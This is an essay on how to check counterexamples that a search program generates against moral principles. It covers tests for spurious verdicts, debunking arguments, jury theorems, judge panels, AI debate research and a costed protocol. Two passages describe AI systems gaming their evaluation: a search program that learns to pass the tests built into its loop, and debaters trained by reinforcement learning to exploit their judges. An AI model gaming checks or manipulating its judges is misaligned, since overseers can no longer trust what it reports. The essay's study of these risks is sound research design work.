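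Moral realists think that there are moral facts, which hold whatever anyone believes. On their view, a judge who says that interracial marriage is wrong is mistaken because such marriages are permissible, even if neither he nor anyone he knows ever changes their mind. Mistakes are then easy to define but hard to detect, because nobody can look up the moral facts. A test can only give indirect evidence that a verdict is unreliable, for instance that the judge answers differently when the same story is reworded.

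Other philosophers think that moral truth depends on what we would accept after full reflection. On this view, the judge is mistaken if he would give up his verdict once he knew the facts, was calm and had compared it with his other beliefs. Researchers can test part of this by giving him information and time and then asking again. If he changes his mind, he was probably mistaken, though more reflection might change it back. If he keeps his verdict, he may still be mistaken, because he may not have reflected enough.

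Reflection might also lead different people to different answers. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, raises this objection to Rawls's later view that we construct principles of justice from our conception of ourselves and our relation to society. Peoples with different conceptions might construct different principles, and then nobody could call one set true and the other false.

Relativists accept that result. They hold that an act is right or wrong only by the standards of some person or culture. The judge can still be mistaken if his verdict conflicts with his own standards, perhaps because he also believes that adults may marry whomever they like as long as they harm nobody. Researchers can ask him about his standards and point out the conflict. But if his standards do condemn the marriage, a relativist has no grounds for calling the verdict mistaken. On this view, a rejection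 refutes a principle only for people who share the judge's standards, so anyone running a search has to say whose principle they are testing.

In practice the views mostly agree. On all of them, a misreading is a mistake, and it counts against a verdict if it changes with wording that the judge thinks shouldn't matter. They differ over a bias that everybody has and nobody would give up on reflection, because only a realist can call it a mistake.

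### Testing a single rejection

The easiest test is to ask whether the judge understood the facts and accepted them. Asking about the red stains would have caught the beetroot error. Acceptance is harder to check, as a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt illustrates. A brother and sister on vacation decide to sleep together once. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret, and feel closer afterwards. Singer reports that most people quickly call this wrong and then look for reasons. Some mention inbreeding until they remember the contraception, and others say that the two might get hurt, although in the story they don't. A judge whose verdict depends on either reason is judging a story with risks that Haidt's version excludes.

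We can identify some of these cases by asking judges what they think would really happen. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, thinks disbelief helps explain Greene and colleagues' results about pushing a man off a footbridge. He suspects some readers also imagined the man fighting back and endangering whoever pushed him. Greene (2010), in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, a self-described work in progress, replies that adjusting for people's expectations reduced the gap between ratings of the switch and footbridge cases by only about 10%. The adjustment can't account for expectations that people had but didn't report.

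Researchers can also have new judges read the same facts with different wording, emphasis and order. If the rejections disappear, they came from the wording. If they remain, they may still come from a bias about the situation itself, such as a reaction to a shove that every version describes. Every version may also leave out the same fact. For example, if every retelling of Socrates's story omitted what the mad friend meant to do, readers of all of them would assume he meant to hurt someone.

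A held-out judge is someone whose verdicts played no part in the search. If a case survived because one reader skipped a word, ten new readers will seldom all make the same mistake. Held-out judges help less against a bias they share with the original judge. Singer remarks that a philosopher who found moral ideas common to all cultures may have shown only that our shared evolution gave us the same intuitions.

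Another test is to tell the judge how the case was found and ask whether he stands by his verdict. The researchers could say that a program wrote 10,000 cases, that this is one of 585 on which someone rejected the principle, and that blood and shouting appear in a surprising number of those 585. The numbers alone don't help much, because they apply equally to genuine and spurious rejections and would make a sensible judge less confident about all of them. The remark about blood is more useful, since he can think about whether the blood affected him. But knowing about an influence doesn't always remove it. The philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study who knew trolley problems well were as influenced by the order of the cases as anyone else. A judge may also overcorrect and give up a sound verdict because he doesn't want to look gullible.

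The most demanding test is to ask for a reason and apply it to new cases. A reason that fits only the original case proves little, because people can produce one for almost any choice. Greene cites an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among several pairs of pantyhose laid out in a row. They explained their choices by the knit, sheerness or elasticity, but the pairs were identical, and people preferred the ones on the right.

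Suppose a judge says Tom should keep the rifle because Karl would shoot someone with it. This reason implies that Tom also shouldn't give the rifle to a calm man with the same plan, but may return it to a hunter who has cut his lip in a fall. Most people would accept both verdicts. If the judge instead says Tom should keep it because Karl is bleeding, the reason implies that we shouldn't return an injured hiker's phone, which nobody would accept.

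Many sound verdicts would fail this test, though, because good reasons are hard to state. Berker observes that nearly every principle proposed to explain our verdicts on trolley cases gives the wrong answer in some variant. One proposed principle is that we may not start a new threat that seriously harms a particular person. Frances Kamm's counterexample is a trolley heading for five people sitting on a giant turntable. Pushing the turntable swings them out of the way but rams it into a bystander, who dies. She thinks we may push it. So philosophers who have worked on the problem for decades may be right about the footbridge case without having a reason that holds in every case.

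A spurious verdict can also pass if a clever judge finds a reason that happens to fit the new cases. Greene thinks philosophers who defend rights and duties mostly do this, building theories around conclusions they reached by gut reaction.

### What several tests achieve together

No test is perfect, but several imperfect tests can be powerful together. In the earlier example, 90 rejections were genuine and 495 were spurious. If 80% of the genuine ones and 20% of the spurious ones pass a test, 72 genuine and 99 spurious rejections remain, so the genuine share rises from 15% to 42%. The table shows the effect of adding more tests with the same pass rates and independent errors.

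| Rejections left | Genuine | Spurious | Sound share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| After one test | 72 | 99 | 42% |
| After two tests | 58 | 20 | 74% |
| After three tests | 46 | 4 | 92% |

Each test multiplies the odds that a rejection is genuine by 80/20, or 4, so after k tests the odds are

(90/495) × 4ᵏ.

The formula assumes that spurious rejections that pass one test are no more likely than others to pass the next, which is often false. Suppose the 99 that survive redescription all depend on the physical force of a shove, and that held-out judges dislike shoving as much as the original judge did. Then perhaps 79 of them (80%) also pass the next test, and the share of sound rejections stays at 42%. Two tests that miss the same bias are little better than one. Comprehension questions and redescription are a better pair, because readers who misunderstand the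 story and readers swayed by its wording usually go wrong for different reasons.

Some mistaken rejections pass even good tests. If the principle were true, the same judge would still reject it about 500 times, and 20 of those rejections would pass two independent tests, so finding 20 is not evidence that the principle is false. A researcher who finds 77, as in the table, has good evidence that it is false, although she may not know which of the 77 refute it.

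She also needs to know the pass rates, which she could estimate by mixing in cases whose status nobody disputes. For the principle that we should always return what we borrow, she could use Socrates's mad friend as a genuine counterexample and the beetroot knife as a spurious one. The real pass rate for spurious rejections is probably higher than her estimate, because errors a search has selected tend to be harder to catch than errors she planted.

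### Why a test inside the loop stops working

Building the tests into the search and rewarding the program only for rejections that pass saves money, because people don't have to read cases that a simple check would have thrown out. But the program then learns to pass the tests, which may make them less reliable.

Suppose the program writes one variant of each of the 72 genuine and 99 spurious rejections that passed the test, and that the variants of the genuine ones are also genuine. If the judge rejects the principle on 90% of the genuine variants, that gives about 65 rejections, and if 80% of those pass the test, 52 are left. The spurious rejections passed the test for some reason, such as a bias that survives redescription, and most of their variants have the same problem. If the judge rejects the principle on 90% of these variants, that gives 89 spurious rejections, and if 90% of those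 pass, 80 are left.

The share of sound cases is 42% before the test and 39% after it. A researcher who still believed the test multiplied the odds by four would think the share had risen to 74%. The test's questions haven't changed, but the program has stopped writing the spurious cases that fail it. Lamparth and colleagues found the same problem with repaired reward models.

A test can also enter the loop by accident. A researcher runs the final test, dislikes the results, adjusts the program and tries again. After a dozen rounds she has selected a program that does well on that test, even though the program never received a score. The safest arrangement is to put the quick checks inside the loop, accept that they will lose most of their power, and save at least one different test to run once, at the end.

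### Explaining a verdict away

A debunking argument traces a verdict to its cause and concludes that the verdict is not evidence, because that cause has nothing to do with whether the verdict is true.

Singer uses such an argument to defend utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Critics often attack utilitarianism with cases like H. J. McCloskey's, in which a sheriff can stop a mob from lynching half a dozen innocent people by framing one innocent man. Utilitarianism seems to tell the sheriff to frame the man, and most people think he shouldn't. Singer grants that such cases are effective against a theory as long as nobody challenges the intuitive verdict. But he thinks we often should challenge it, and he uses the footbridge case to explain why.

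Singer argues that for most of our evolutionary history, people lived in small groups and could hurt one another only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling. We therefore have quick emotional reactions to that kind of violence. Diverting a trolley with a switch resembles nothing our ancestors did, so it doesn't set off the same reaction. Singer thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago. He concludes that we should push the man off the footbridge, and that philosophers are wasting their time looking for a principle that justifies treating the two cases differently.

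Some of the evidence Singer used has not held up. In early experiments by Greene and colleagues, people who approved of harming someone face to face to save others took longer to answer than people who disapproved. Singer took this as a sign that their reasoning had overcome an emotional response. Berker points out that the averages included stories about appalling acts that almost everyone condemned quickly, which made disapproval look faster. Greene acknowledges that these response times don't support the theory. He adds that in a later experiment a distracting task slowed utilitarian answers but not the others. Berker notes that the task didn't make utilitarian answers less common. *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment* describes more recent research as rejecting a sharp division between cognition and emotion.

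Berker's main objection would stand even if the science were perfect. He sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. The emotional reactions behind verdicts like the one on the footbridge respond to how personal a killing is.
2. How personal a killing is has no moral relevance.
3. So these reactions respond to something morally irrelevant.
4. So the verdicts they produce, unlike utilitarian verdicts, carry no weight.

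No experiment could establish step 2, because it is a moral intuition, like the verdict it is supposed to discredit. Once we accept it, we don't need the brain scans, because a verdict that responds to an irrelevant feature is no better if reasoning produced it. Step 4 follows only if utilitarian verdicts do better. A critic of utilitarianism will say that they do worse, because they ignore something relevant, such as the fact that people are separate individuals and not containers of well-being. Appealing to evolution doesn't help either side, since it presumably shaped all our intuitions. But Singer argues that evolution gave us little concern for strangers in general, so the belief that five deaths are worse than one is more likely to come from reason, which Berker finds hard to believe.

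Berker accepts that killing with bare hands is morally no different from killing from a distance, but he doubts that such a crude distinction explains our verdicts. If the real cause of those verdicts were something closer to "starts a new threat that harms a particular person", far fewer people would call it morally irrelevant.

Unless the judge misread the case, someone has to decide which of its features are irrelevant before a rejection can be called genuine or spurious. If a defender of the principle decides, he can dismiss any rejection he likes.

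### Replies to Berker

Greene agrees that his argument needs a moral premise but denies that this makes the science unnecessary. He compares it to research showing that a defendant's race affects jury decisions in capital cases. If we add the premise that race ought to be irrelevant, it follows that some of those decisions are unfair. The premise is moral, but nobody could reach the conclusion without the research.

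A test of counterexamples can rely on values we already hold, though Greene recognizes that one could object that this example does only that. If judges agree beforehand that a bloody lip shouldn't matter, and an experiment shows that it changed their verdicts, the verdicts fail by the judges' own standards. A realist, a believer in reflection and a relativist can all count that against the verdicts.

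*Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science* (Lott, 2016) sets out and criticizes a more ambitious argument that Greene made in 2014. Greene imagines a brother and sister who grew up apart, fall in love as adults and take precautions against having children. Many people still condemn them. Greene explains this by arguing that an aversion to incest evolved because it prevented birth defects. That risk is absent here, so he concludes that we shouldn't condemn the couple unless we have some other reason to.

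Lott answers that the origin of the aversion doesn't matter, because whether we should condemn the couple depends only on whether there is a good reason to. This is convincing if a moral judgment needs a stated reason to count. But the method of cases gives a verdict some weight before anyone can explain it, much as a court gives weight to a witness who can't say how he recognized a face. If we learn that the witness would have picked out the same man whether or not he was guilty, we should trust him less. Greene's explanation would weaken an unexplained verdict in the same way if we would feel the aversion whether or not the couple had done anything wrong.

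Greene's other argument in that article doesn't depend on naming an irrelevant feature. Its central premise, which he calls the No Cognitive Miracles Principle, is that we should rely more on conscious reasoning for problems with which we have too little experience, because gut reactions are least reliable there. Greene suggests two signs that a problem is unfamiliar in this sense. One is that it arises from recent cultural developments, and the other is that people disagree about what to do when they don't seem to disagree about the nonmoral facts.

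Dale (2020) criticizes this notion of unfamiliarity in *Neurons and normativity*. One difficulty is that disagreement is a very broad sign of it. Almost any counterexample worth arguing about divides people who accept the same facts, so under this principle we would have to discount our gut reactions to all of them. We would also have to discount the gut reactions of people who find the moral principle's answer acceptable, which leaves both sides with less evidence.

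Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell offer a more modest defense of debunking, based on consistency. If our verdicts on two cases differ only because of a feature that we ourselves consider irrelevant, we should stop treating the cases differently. They think that Greene's research, if accurate, undermines attempts to justify both trolley verdicts but doesn't discredit the side that defends rights and duties. We should give up one of the two verdicts, but we don't know which, as with Unger's pair of the injured trespasser and the charity letter. Similarly, an experiment can show that our verdicts on a program's counterexample and on its altered version can't both be right. To count the rejection as spurious, we also need a reason to trust our verdict on the altered version more.

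Jonathan Weinberg argued in 2007 that a source of evidence can be fallible and still deserve trust, as long as we can detect and correct its errors. This can involve checking the source against other sources and against itself, finding out when it goes wrong, and understanding how it works. He thinks philosophers' use of intuitions does badly on these counts. The tests above can be seen as an attempt to do better. Redescription checks a judge against himself, and experiments on force, order and wording identify conditions in which verdicts are shaky.

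Checking whether a judge is consistent requires fewer contested moral premises than a debunking argument does. To show that he has contradicted himself, we only need to agree that two texts describe the same case, and people on opposite sides of a moral dispute can usually agree on that. These checks are less useful when a judge makes the same error every time. If he always gives too much weight to physical force, he will pass every check, and to call him wrong we need a moral claim about how much force matters.

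### Dismissing a sound refutation

Someone defending a moral principle can easily use research on bias to explain away an unwelcome intuition. If they can always blame some vivid detail or odd stipulation in the counterexample, they never have to give up the principle.

Strict testing can have the same result even when everyone is honest. Each test in the example screens out a fifth of the genuine refutations that reach it. The 414 rejections that fail the first test include 18 genuine ones. If a case must pass five tests, only about 29 of the 90 genuine refutations remain. If a principle had only one devastating counterexample, there would be about a two in three chance that the tests would screen it out.

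Part of the remedy is to keep rejections that fail only one of the five tests. If the tests are independent, such a rejection still has a 92% chance of being genuine, because the four passes multiply the odds by 256 and the one failure divides them by four. Keeping every rejection that passes at least four tests would retain 66 of the 90 genuine refutations and let in about three spurious ones.

Berker gives a reason to be cautious about dismissing verdicts because of their causes. He imagines that the part of the brain that is active when we commit a certain logical blunder is also active when we judge that killing infants is wrong, and asks whether we would be willing to start killing babies on those grounds. He thinks that unless the judgment itself contains the blunder, we should keep trusting it and wait for neuroscientists to draw finer distinctions. The same goes for biases in general.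 Vivid details often mislead judges, which is a reason to check a verdict about a vivid case, but dismissing the verdict requires showing that the details misled judges in that case.

Sometimes the detail that grips the judge is what makes the act wrong. An eighteenth-century slaveholder might believe that owners can treat their property as they please. If a critic's description of a flogging horrified readers, he could answer that they were reacting to the blood and the screams, and that a calmer account would get a calmer response. He may be right about that, but the account is vivid because a flogging is violent and painful, and leaving out the pain would describe a different act. A minimal pair would show that the screams changed readers' verdicts, but he would be wrong to conclude that those verdicts were spurious.

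People also tend to apply debunking explanations selectively. Harman (2015), in *Is It Reasonable to Rely on Intuition in Ethics*, points out that Singer's argument for giving to famine relief relies on a verdict about a particular case, the drowning child. Singer's explanation of our reaction to the footbridge case seems to apply there too, since our ancestors could pull a nearby child out of the water a million years ago, but nobody could send money to strangers overseas until recently. If that history discredits our horror at pushing the man, it should also make us suspicious of our horror at leaving the child.

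Singer could leave out the child drowning in the pond and start from Henry Sidgwick's axiom that, from the point of view of the universe, the good of any one individual matters no more than the good of any other. But then he would have less to say to someone who doubts the axiom. Anyone who dismisses a counterexample because of a bias should check whether the same bias produced the intuitions that support the principle.

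Haidt's siblings are a harder case. Many people run out of reasons and say they just know it was wrong. Their verdict could be a leftover from evolution, but they may also sense a reason they can't produce on demand. The siblings took a serious risk with their relationship, and the story's happy ending doesn't make that wise. Lott lists other considerations that someone might develop, such as respect for persons, the importance of certain boundaries in families, and the harm that a more permissive rule might do in the long run. None of these shows that the condemnation is right, but they do show that failing to give reasons in an interview is weak evidence that it is baseless.

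The people who decide which verdicts to dismiss have their own interests and loyalties. Hauskeller (2015), in *Peter Singer on Ethics and Intuitions*, complains that ethicists, especially utilitarian ones, increasingly cite science as if it clearly showed common moral convictions to be wrong. Cameron (2014) argues that powerful social forces impair our ability to tell which intuitions are mistaken. If so, a group that benefits from a principle may sincerely see bias in every objection to it.

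A few precautions make it harder to dismiss a genuine refutation as a mistake. Before the search begins, researchers can list the features they consider irrelevant, while nobody knows yet which counterexamples the list will cast doubt on. They can ask people who haven't heard of the principle whether a feature matters. A researcher who wants to dismiss a rejection can say in advance which result would change his mind. For example, he might agree to accept the counterexample if most readers still reject the principle after he rewrites the story in the plainest words that keep the facts.

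These precautions won't help when the two sides disagree about whether a feature matters morally. The slaveholder would have put the victim's suffering on his list of irrelevant features. Researchers should then record the rejection as unresolved and name the disputed feature, because calling it spurious would decide the argument in the principle's favor.

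## Panels of judges that resist manipulative cases

A search can produce rejections faster than anyone can test them. Researchers can also make the verdicts more reliable by choosing judges carefully, asking several about each case and controlling what they read.

John Rawls described a competent moral judge in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). She needs no more than normal intelligence. She knows the ordinary facts of the world and the particular facts of the case, looks for reasons on both sides and is willing to change her mind. She knows her own emotional and moral leanings and tries to allow for them, and she can imagine each of the conflicting interests as if it were her own. Rawls did not define competence by a judge's answers, because he wanted to use those answers to test principles.

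For Rawls, even a competent judge's verdict counts only under certain conditions. Everyone concerned must have had a fair chance to state their side. The judge must not reach her verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle, since a verdict deduced from a principle isn't a fair test of it. Other competent judges must agree with her about similar cases. Rawls also excluded hypothetical cases, which would rule out nearly every case a search program writes.

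He expected individual leanings to "tend to be canceled out" once we included many people's judgments on a wide variety of cases. That is plausible for leanings that differ from person to person, but leanings that everyone shares don't cancel out.

### What a majority can and cannot correct

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed how a majority vote can be more reliable than the individual voters. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and has an odd number of members to avoid ties. If every member has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and their errors are independent, then the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased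 towards the truth.

If five judges each err with probability e, the majority is wrong with probability

10e³(1 − e)² + 5e⁴(1 − e) + e⁵.

For e = 5% this is 0.12%, or about one case in 860.

The result depends on independence, an assumption that Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call "notoriously violated". Judges who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake because they read the same description, share a language or grew up with the same ideas. Suppose 2% of cases contain something that fools each judge 80% of the time, while on the other 98% each judge errs independently 5% of the time.

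| Judges | Majority wrong on ordinary cases | Majority wrong on cases with the shared bias | Majority wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% | 6.5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 90% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 94% | 2.0% |
| 11 | under 0.001% | 99% | 2.0% |
| 101 | almost never | almost always | 2.0% |

Five judges are much better than one, but adding more does not remove the last 2% of errors. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that large groups are fallible but still better than small ones. The version of this theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires judges to be well placed to see the truth at least as often as they are badly placed. For instance, a judge's chance of being right must be 60% at least as often as it is 40%.

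A search breaks that condition by choosing the cases. Suppose a true principle is tested on 10,000 cases with these error rates. One judge wrongly rejects it 650 times, and 160 of those mistakes come from the shared bias. A panel of five makes only 200 mistakes, but 188 of them come from the shared bias. If the program then writes a variant of every rejected case, and the variants inherit the bias, the single judge rejects the principle on 23% of the variants of his rejected cases, and the panel does so on 89% of its own. Removing the random errors makes the panel's rejections a clearer signal of where the shared errors are. One judge would be wrong on only 76% of the panel's second batch, so the extra judges now do harm.

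Condorcet's theorem also assumes that a moral question has a correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this doesn't require moral realism. A society could have constructed the correct answer, as long as it did so before the panel votes.

### Choosing the judges

A panel can reduce the effect of a shared bias by including judges who don't have it. If the bias affects people of only one moral outlook, and they hold two of the five seats, the majority is wrong on about 9% of the biased cases, compared with 94% when all five judges have the bias. This works only if the new judges are roughly as reliable as the ones they replace, since much less reliable judges can make the majority worse.

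Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, surveyed 650 people about their beliefs and selected 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge factual questions about COVID-19. A search for moral counterexamples could likewise select judges by asking about religion, rights and the importance of consequences, without mentioning the principle being tested. Recruiting judges from different countries may not be enough, because the 45-country trolley study found an aversion to killing with one's own muscles in every cultural cluster.

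Philosophers might seem the best judges, since they spend their careers on such cases. In *Moral intuitions*, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) say this requires philosophers' verdicts to be both different from other people's and better. They tested the claim with the story of Jim and the shooting, and again with Switch, where either "you" or a man called John could turn the trolley.

| Share who call turning the trolley permissible | "You" | "John" |
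|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates (earlier study by Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz) | 65% | 90% |
| 49 professional philosophers | 89% | 64% |

The philosophers' verdicts depended on the pronoun as much as the students' did, but in the opposite direction. In a panel with equal numbers of each, these biases would have cancelled out, with 77% approving under both descriptions. But the biases may not exist. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested for the same effect in a larger, preregistered study, which they describe for Daily Nous. They found no significant effect in either group and conclude that there is probably none.

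They also tested four other framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one scenario, a man named Carl can save five swimmers from a shark by making loud noises that draw it towards him, but it will then kill a fisherman in its path. Some participants read that the noises "will result in" the swimmers being saved, others that they will result in the fisherman being killed, and all said whether Carl should make them. Across all the scenarios, framing swayed both groups, and its effect was somewhat but not significantly smaller among the philosophers. The shark wording swayed the laypeople but not the philosophers, who were swayed by the framing of a scenario modelled on the disease problem. Wiegmann conceded in the comments that the shark result would not be significant after correcting for testing several effects, though he would bet on a successful replication. In Schwitzgebel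 and Cushman's experiments, order swayed philosophers as much as other academics.

Several philosophers still defend expert judges. Egler and Ross (2018), in *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, argue that a more precise account of the judges' skills partly vindicates them. Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, thinks that expertise with thought experiments depends on how one considers the scenarios, so a quick survey may not reveal it. However, Maćkiewicz (2023) notes that when philosophers do answer differently from other people, training may not be the reason, because people with unusual intuitions may be the ones who choose to study philosophy.

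This suggests that a panel should include philosophers as one group among several. They are good at noticing what a case leaves unspecified, but they will also recognise which principle a trolley case is meant to test, and many will have published a view on that principle.

### What each judge reads

A judge who knows which principle is being tested may defend it, attack it or just apply it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) shows how general beliefs affect particular answers. In one example, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed is more likely to accept a false claim about American aviation policy. Similarly, a utilitarian who sees that utilitarianism is being tested can work out the "right" verdict without consulting her reaction to the case. Hiding the principle prevents some of this, but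 an attentive judge may still guess it after several cases. Giving each judge only a few cases, on several unrelated principles, makes guessing harder.

Each member of the panel should also read a differently worded version of the case. McDonald and colleagues reviewed 109 articles on framing effects in moral judgment, and such effects can sway a whole panel that reads the same words. If a slanted phrase misleads 80% of its readers but appears in only one of five versions, the majority is wrong about 1% of the time instead of 94%. Whoever writes the versions must not be rewarded for rejections, because a program that benefits from the slant would keep it in all five. Varying the wording does not correct a bias that comes from the situation itself.

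Questions about the facts, and about which features are relevant, should go to raters who haven't judged the case, because a judge who has just condemned an act will tend to say that its details are relevant. In an easy example from Rawls, when people claim shares of food, their need for it is relevant and the number of letters in their surnames is not. Most disputed features, such as physical force, are harder to classify, but these raters have no verdict to defend.

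Judges should write down their reasons after giving the verdict. Rawls thought a considered judgment states which interest should come first, without giving reasons. Asking for reasons beforehand encourages a judge to apply a principle. The reasons are useful mainly for catching misreadings. Rahman and colleagues also collected written justifications, but didn't test whether writing them improved accuracy.

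### Hearing the other side

When a program writes a case against a principle, nobody defends the principle. Rawls required that everyone concerned be able to state their side, which suggests adding a defender who tells the judges why the principle's answer might be acceptable. Most of the evidence on this comes from research on AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do.

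In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. In some sessions, one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for an assigned answer, which was correct half the time. In others, two copies argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question both. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single copy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

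The single adviser was more persuasive than those averages suggest. Among judges who began with the right answer, only 49% kept it after hearing one well-sourced adviser argue for the wrong one. Advisers who argued for the right answer were more persuasive, and 75% of the judges who began with the wrong answer switched after hearing one.

Carro and colleagues used ten little-known scientific and technological developments, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the debaters. In their five experiments with people, 507 participants each made one judgment. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The researchers had led about half of the judges to hold a false general belief at the start, which helps explain the low starting accuracy. The judges were choosing between two statements, so even after the debate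 they did only a little better than guessing. When the researchers asked about a related question instead of the one debated, the improvement was small and could have been due to chance. Weaker language models gained little from debate in most settings, and some became less accurate.

Debate may help less with moral cases. Carro and colleagues report earlier findings that it doesn't consistently beat letting judges answer directly unless the debaters have information the judge lacks, but in a thought experiment everybody has the same stipulated facts. A defender can still point out something the judge has overlooked, such as that nobody said what Socrates's mad friend would do with the weapons.

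The defender can also mislead. Nobody trained the debaters in these two experiments to beat their judges, but when other researchers trained debaters with reinforcement learning, they also learned to exploit the judge. A defender rewarded for saving the principle would look for whatever makes people excuse a wrong, such as keeping the victim out of sight. It is safer for a person to write the defence, with a length limit and no reward for winning.

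Judges can also discuss cases with one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussion spreads evidence and perspectives through a group, so a group whose members already think alike gains little from it. Discussion also makes members' judgments more similar, which weakens the independence that made the majority reliable. Carro and colleagues found that when panels of similar judges deliberated, minority members with the right answer gave it up more often than minority members with the wrong answer corrected it, even when those with the right answer were more confident. The pattern was reversed in diverse panels. Most of their experiments used models as judges, so human groups may behave differently.

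For people, weighted voting, in which some votes count for more than others, worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. A moral panel would have trouble choosing the weights. Weighting judges by their record requires knowing when they were right, and weighting them by confidence is unreliable because the vivid detail that causes a mistake can also make judges confident. Equal votes cast before any discussion are easier to defend.

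### Limiting what the search learns

A panel needs regular checks, because its members get tired and the cases change as the program adapts. Researchers can use planted cases for this too, such as a gory description of something harmless. If the panel judges all 20 planted cases correctly, its true error rate on such cases could still be as high as 14% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Researchers should therefore plant many cases and add new ones modelled on flaws that the search has found.

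The number of rounds of feedback matters more than the number of cases. In the arithmetic above, a panel of five was wrong on 2% of the first batch and 89% of the second, so a limit on queries should mainly limit rounds. The program should also receive only the panel's verdict on whether to reject the principle. If it received the vote counts, it could pick out cases that lost three to two and keep adjusting them. At the end, a panel of held-out judges should decide the winning cases.

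### A protocol and its price

These measures fit together as follows.

1. Write down the principle, the question that judges will answer and the features that should not affect the answer.
2. Recruit judges with three different moral outlooks, and set half of each group aside as a final panel.
3. Have a program write 1,000 cases. A language model picks out those where it rejects the principle. People receive 50 of these and ten chosen at random from the rest.
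4. Have an independent writer produce five versions of each of the 60 cases. Two raters check that the versions describe the same situation, that the facts are clear and that the principle implies what the program claims.
5. Show each case to five judges who don't know the principle, one version each, along with 20 planted cases. They give a verdict and then a reason.
6. Tell the program which cases a majority rejected, repeat steps 3 to 5 once with new planted cases, and stop the search.
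7. Select up to 20 of the clearest rejections. A person who accepts the principle writes a 100-word defence of its answer to each, and a critic writes a reply of the same length.
8. Show these cases and ten planted ones to the final panel, with ten judges from each outlook per case. Each judge gives a verdict, reads the exchange and gives a second verdict. The first verdict is necessary because the exchange reveals the principle.
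9. Ask ten new raters, who haven't seen the verdicts, which features of each case should affect the answer.
10. Accept a case as a refutation if most judges of every outlook reject the principle both times, for reasons that the raters consider relevant. If the judges and raters disagree about relevance, record the case as unresolved. Publish the failures too.

The table gives the cost. The 11 minutes for the final panel is the average task length in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, and is probably too long for a 200-word exchange. The other times are guesses.

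| Stage | Judgments | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the versions (two raters, 120 cases) | 240 | 5 | 20 |
| First panel (five judges, 160 cases) | 800 | 2 | 27 |
| Final panel (30 judges, 30 cases) | 900 | 11 | 165 |
| Rating relevance (ten raters, 20 cases) | 200 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 2,140 | | about 220 |

That is somewhat more than the 170 hours one person would need to read 10,000 cases once, and three quarters of the total is spent on 30 cases. Testing a suspicious feature with a minimal pair would add at least 30 judgments per case.

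The protocol would still accept some spurious refutations. If a bias fools 80% of the people in every group, a case that exploits it will get a majority in all three groups of ten about 90% of the time. The defender may change some minds, and the raters may notice that the judges' reasons depend on something irrelevant, such as the use of a pole. But the raters can't catch every bias. For example, they can say that population size should matter, but not whether the judges gave a trillion people enough weight.

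The protocol would also miss genuine refutations. If a case refutes the principle but only 70% of each group can see that it does, the chance of a majority in all three groups is about 61%, and the second vote can only lower it. Requiring every group to agree lets any one group block a refutation, which is dangerous when a principle wrongs people whom few judges resemble. For example, a rule about the treatment of prisoners may look unacceptable mainly to those who have been in prison. Rawls asked judges to imagine other people's interests as their own, but the protocol doesn't check whether they do.

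Rare counterexamples may never come up. If a principle fails in one case in 5,000, there is about a two in three chance that 2,000 randomly written cases will include no failure. More rounds would make finding a failure more likely, but would also give the program more time to find the mistakes that the whole panel shares.
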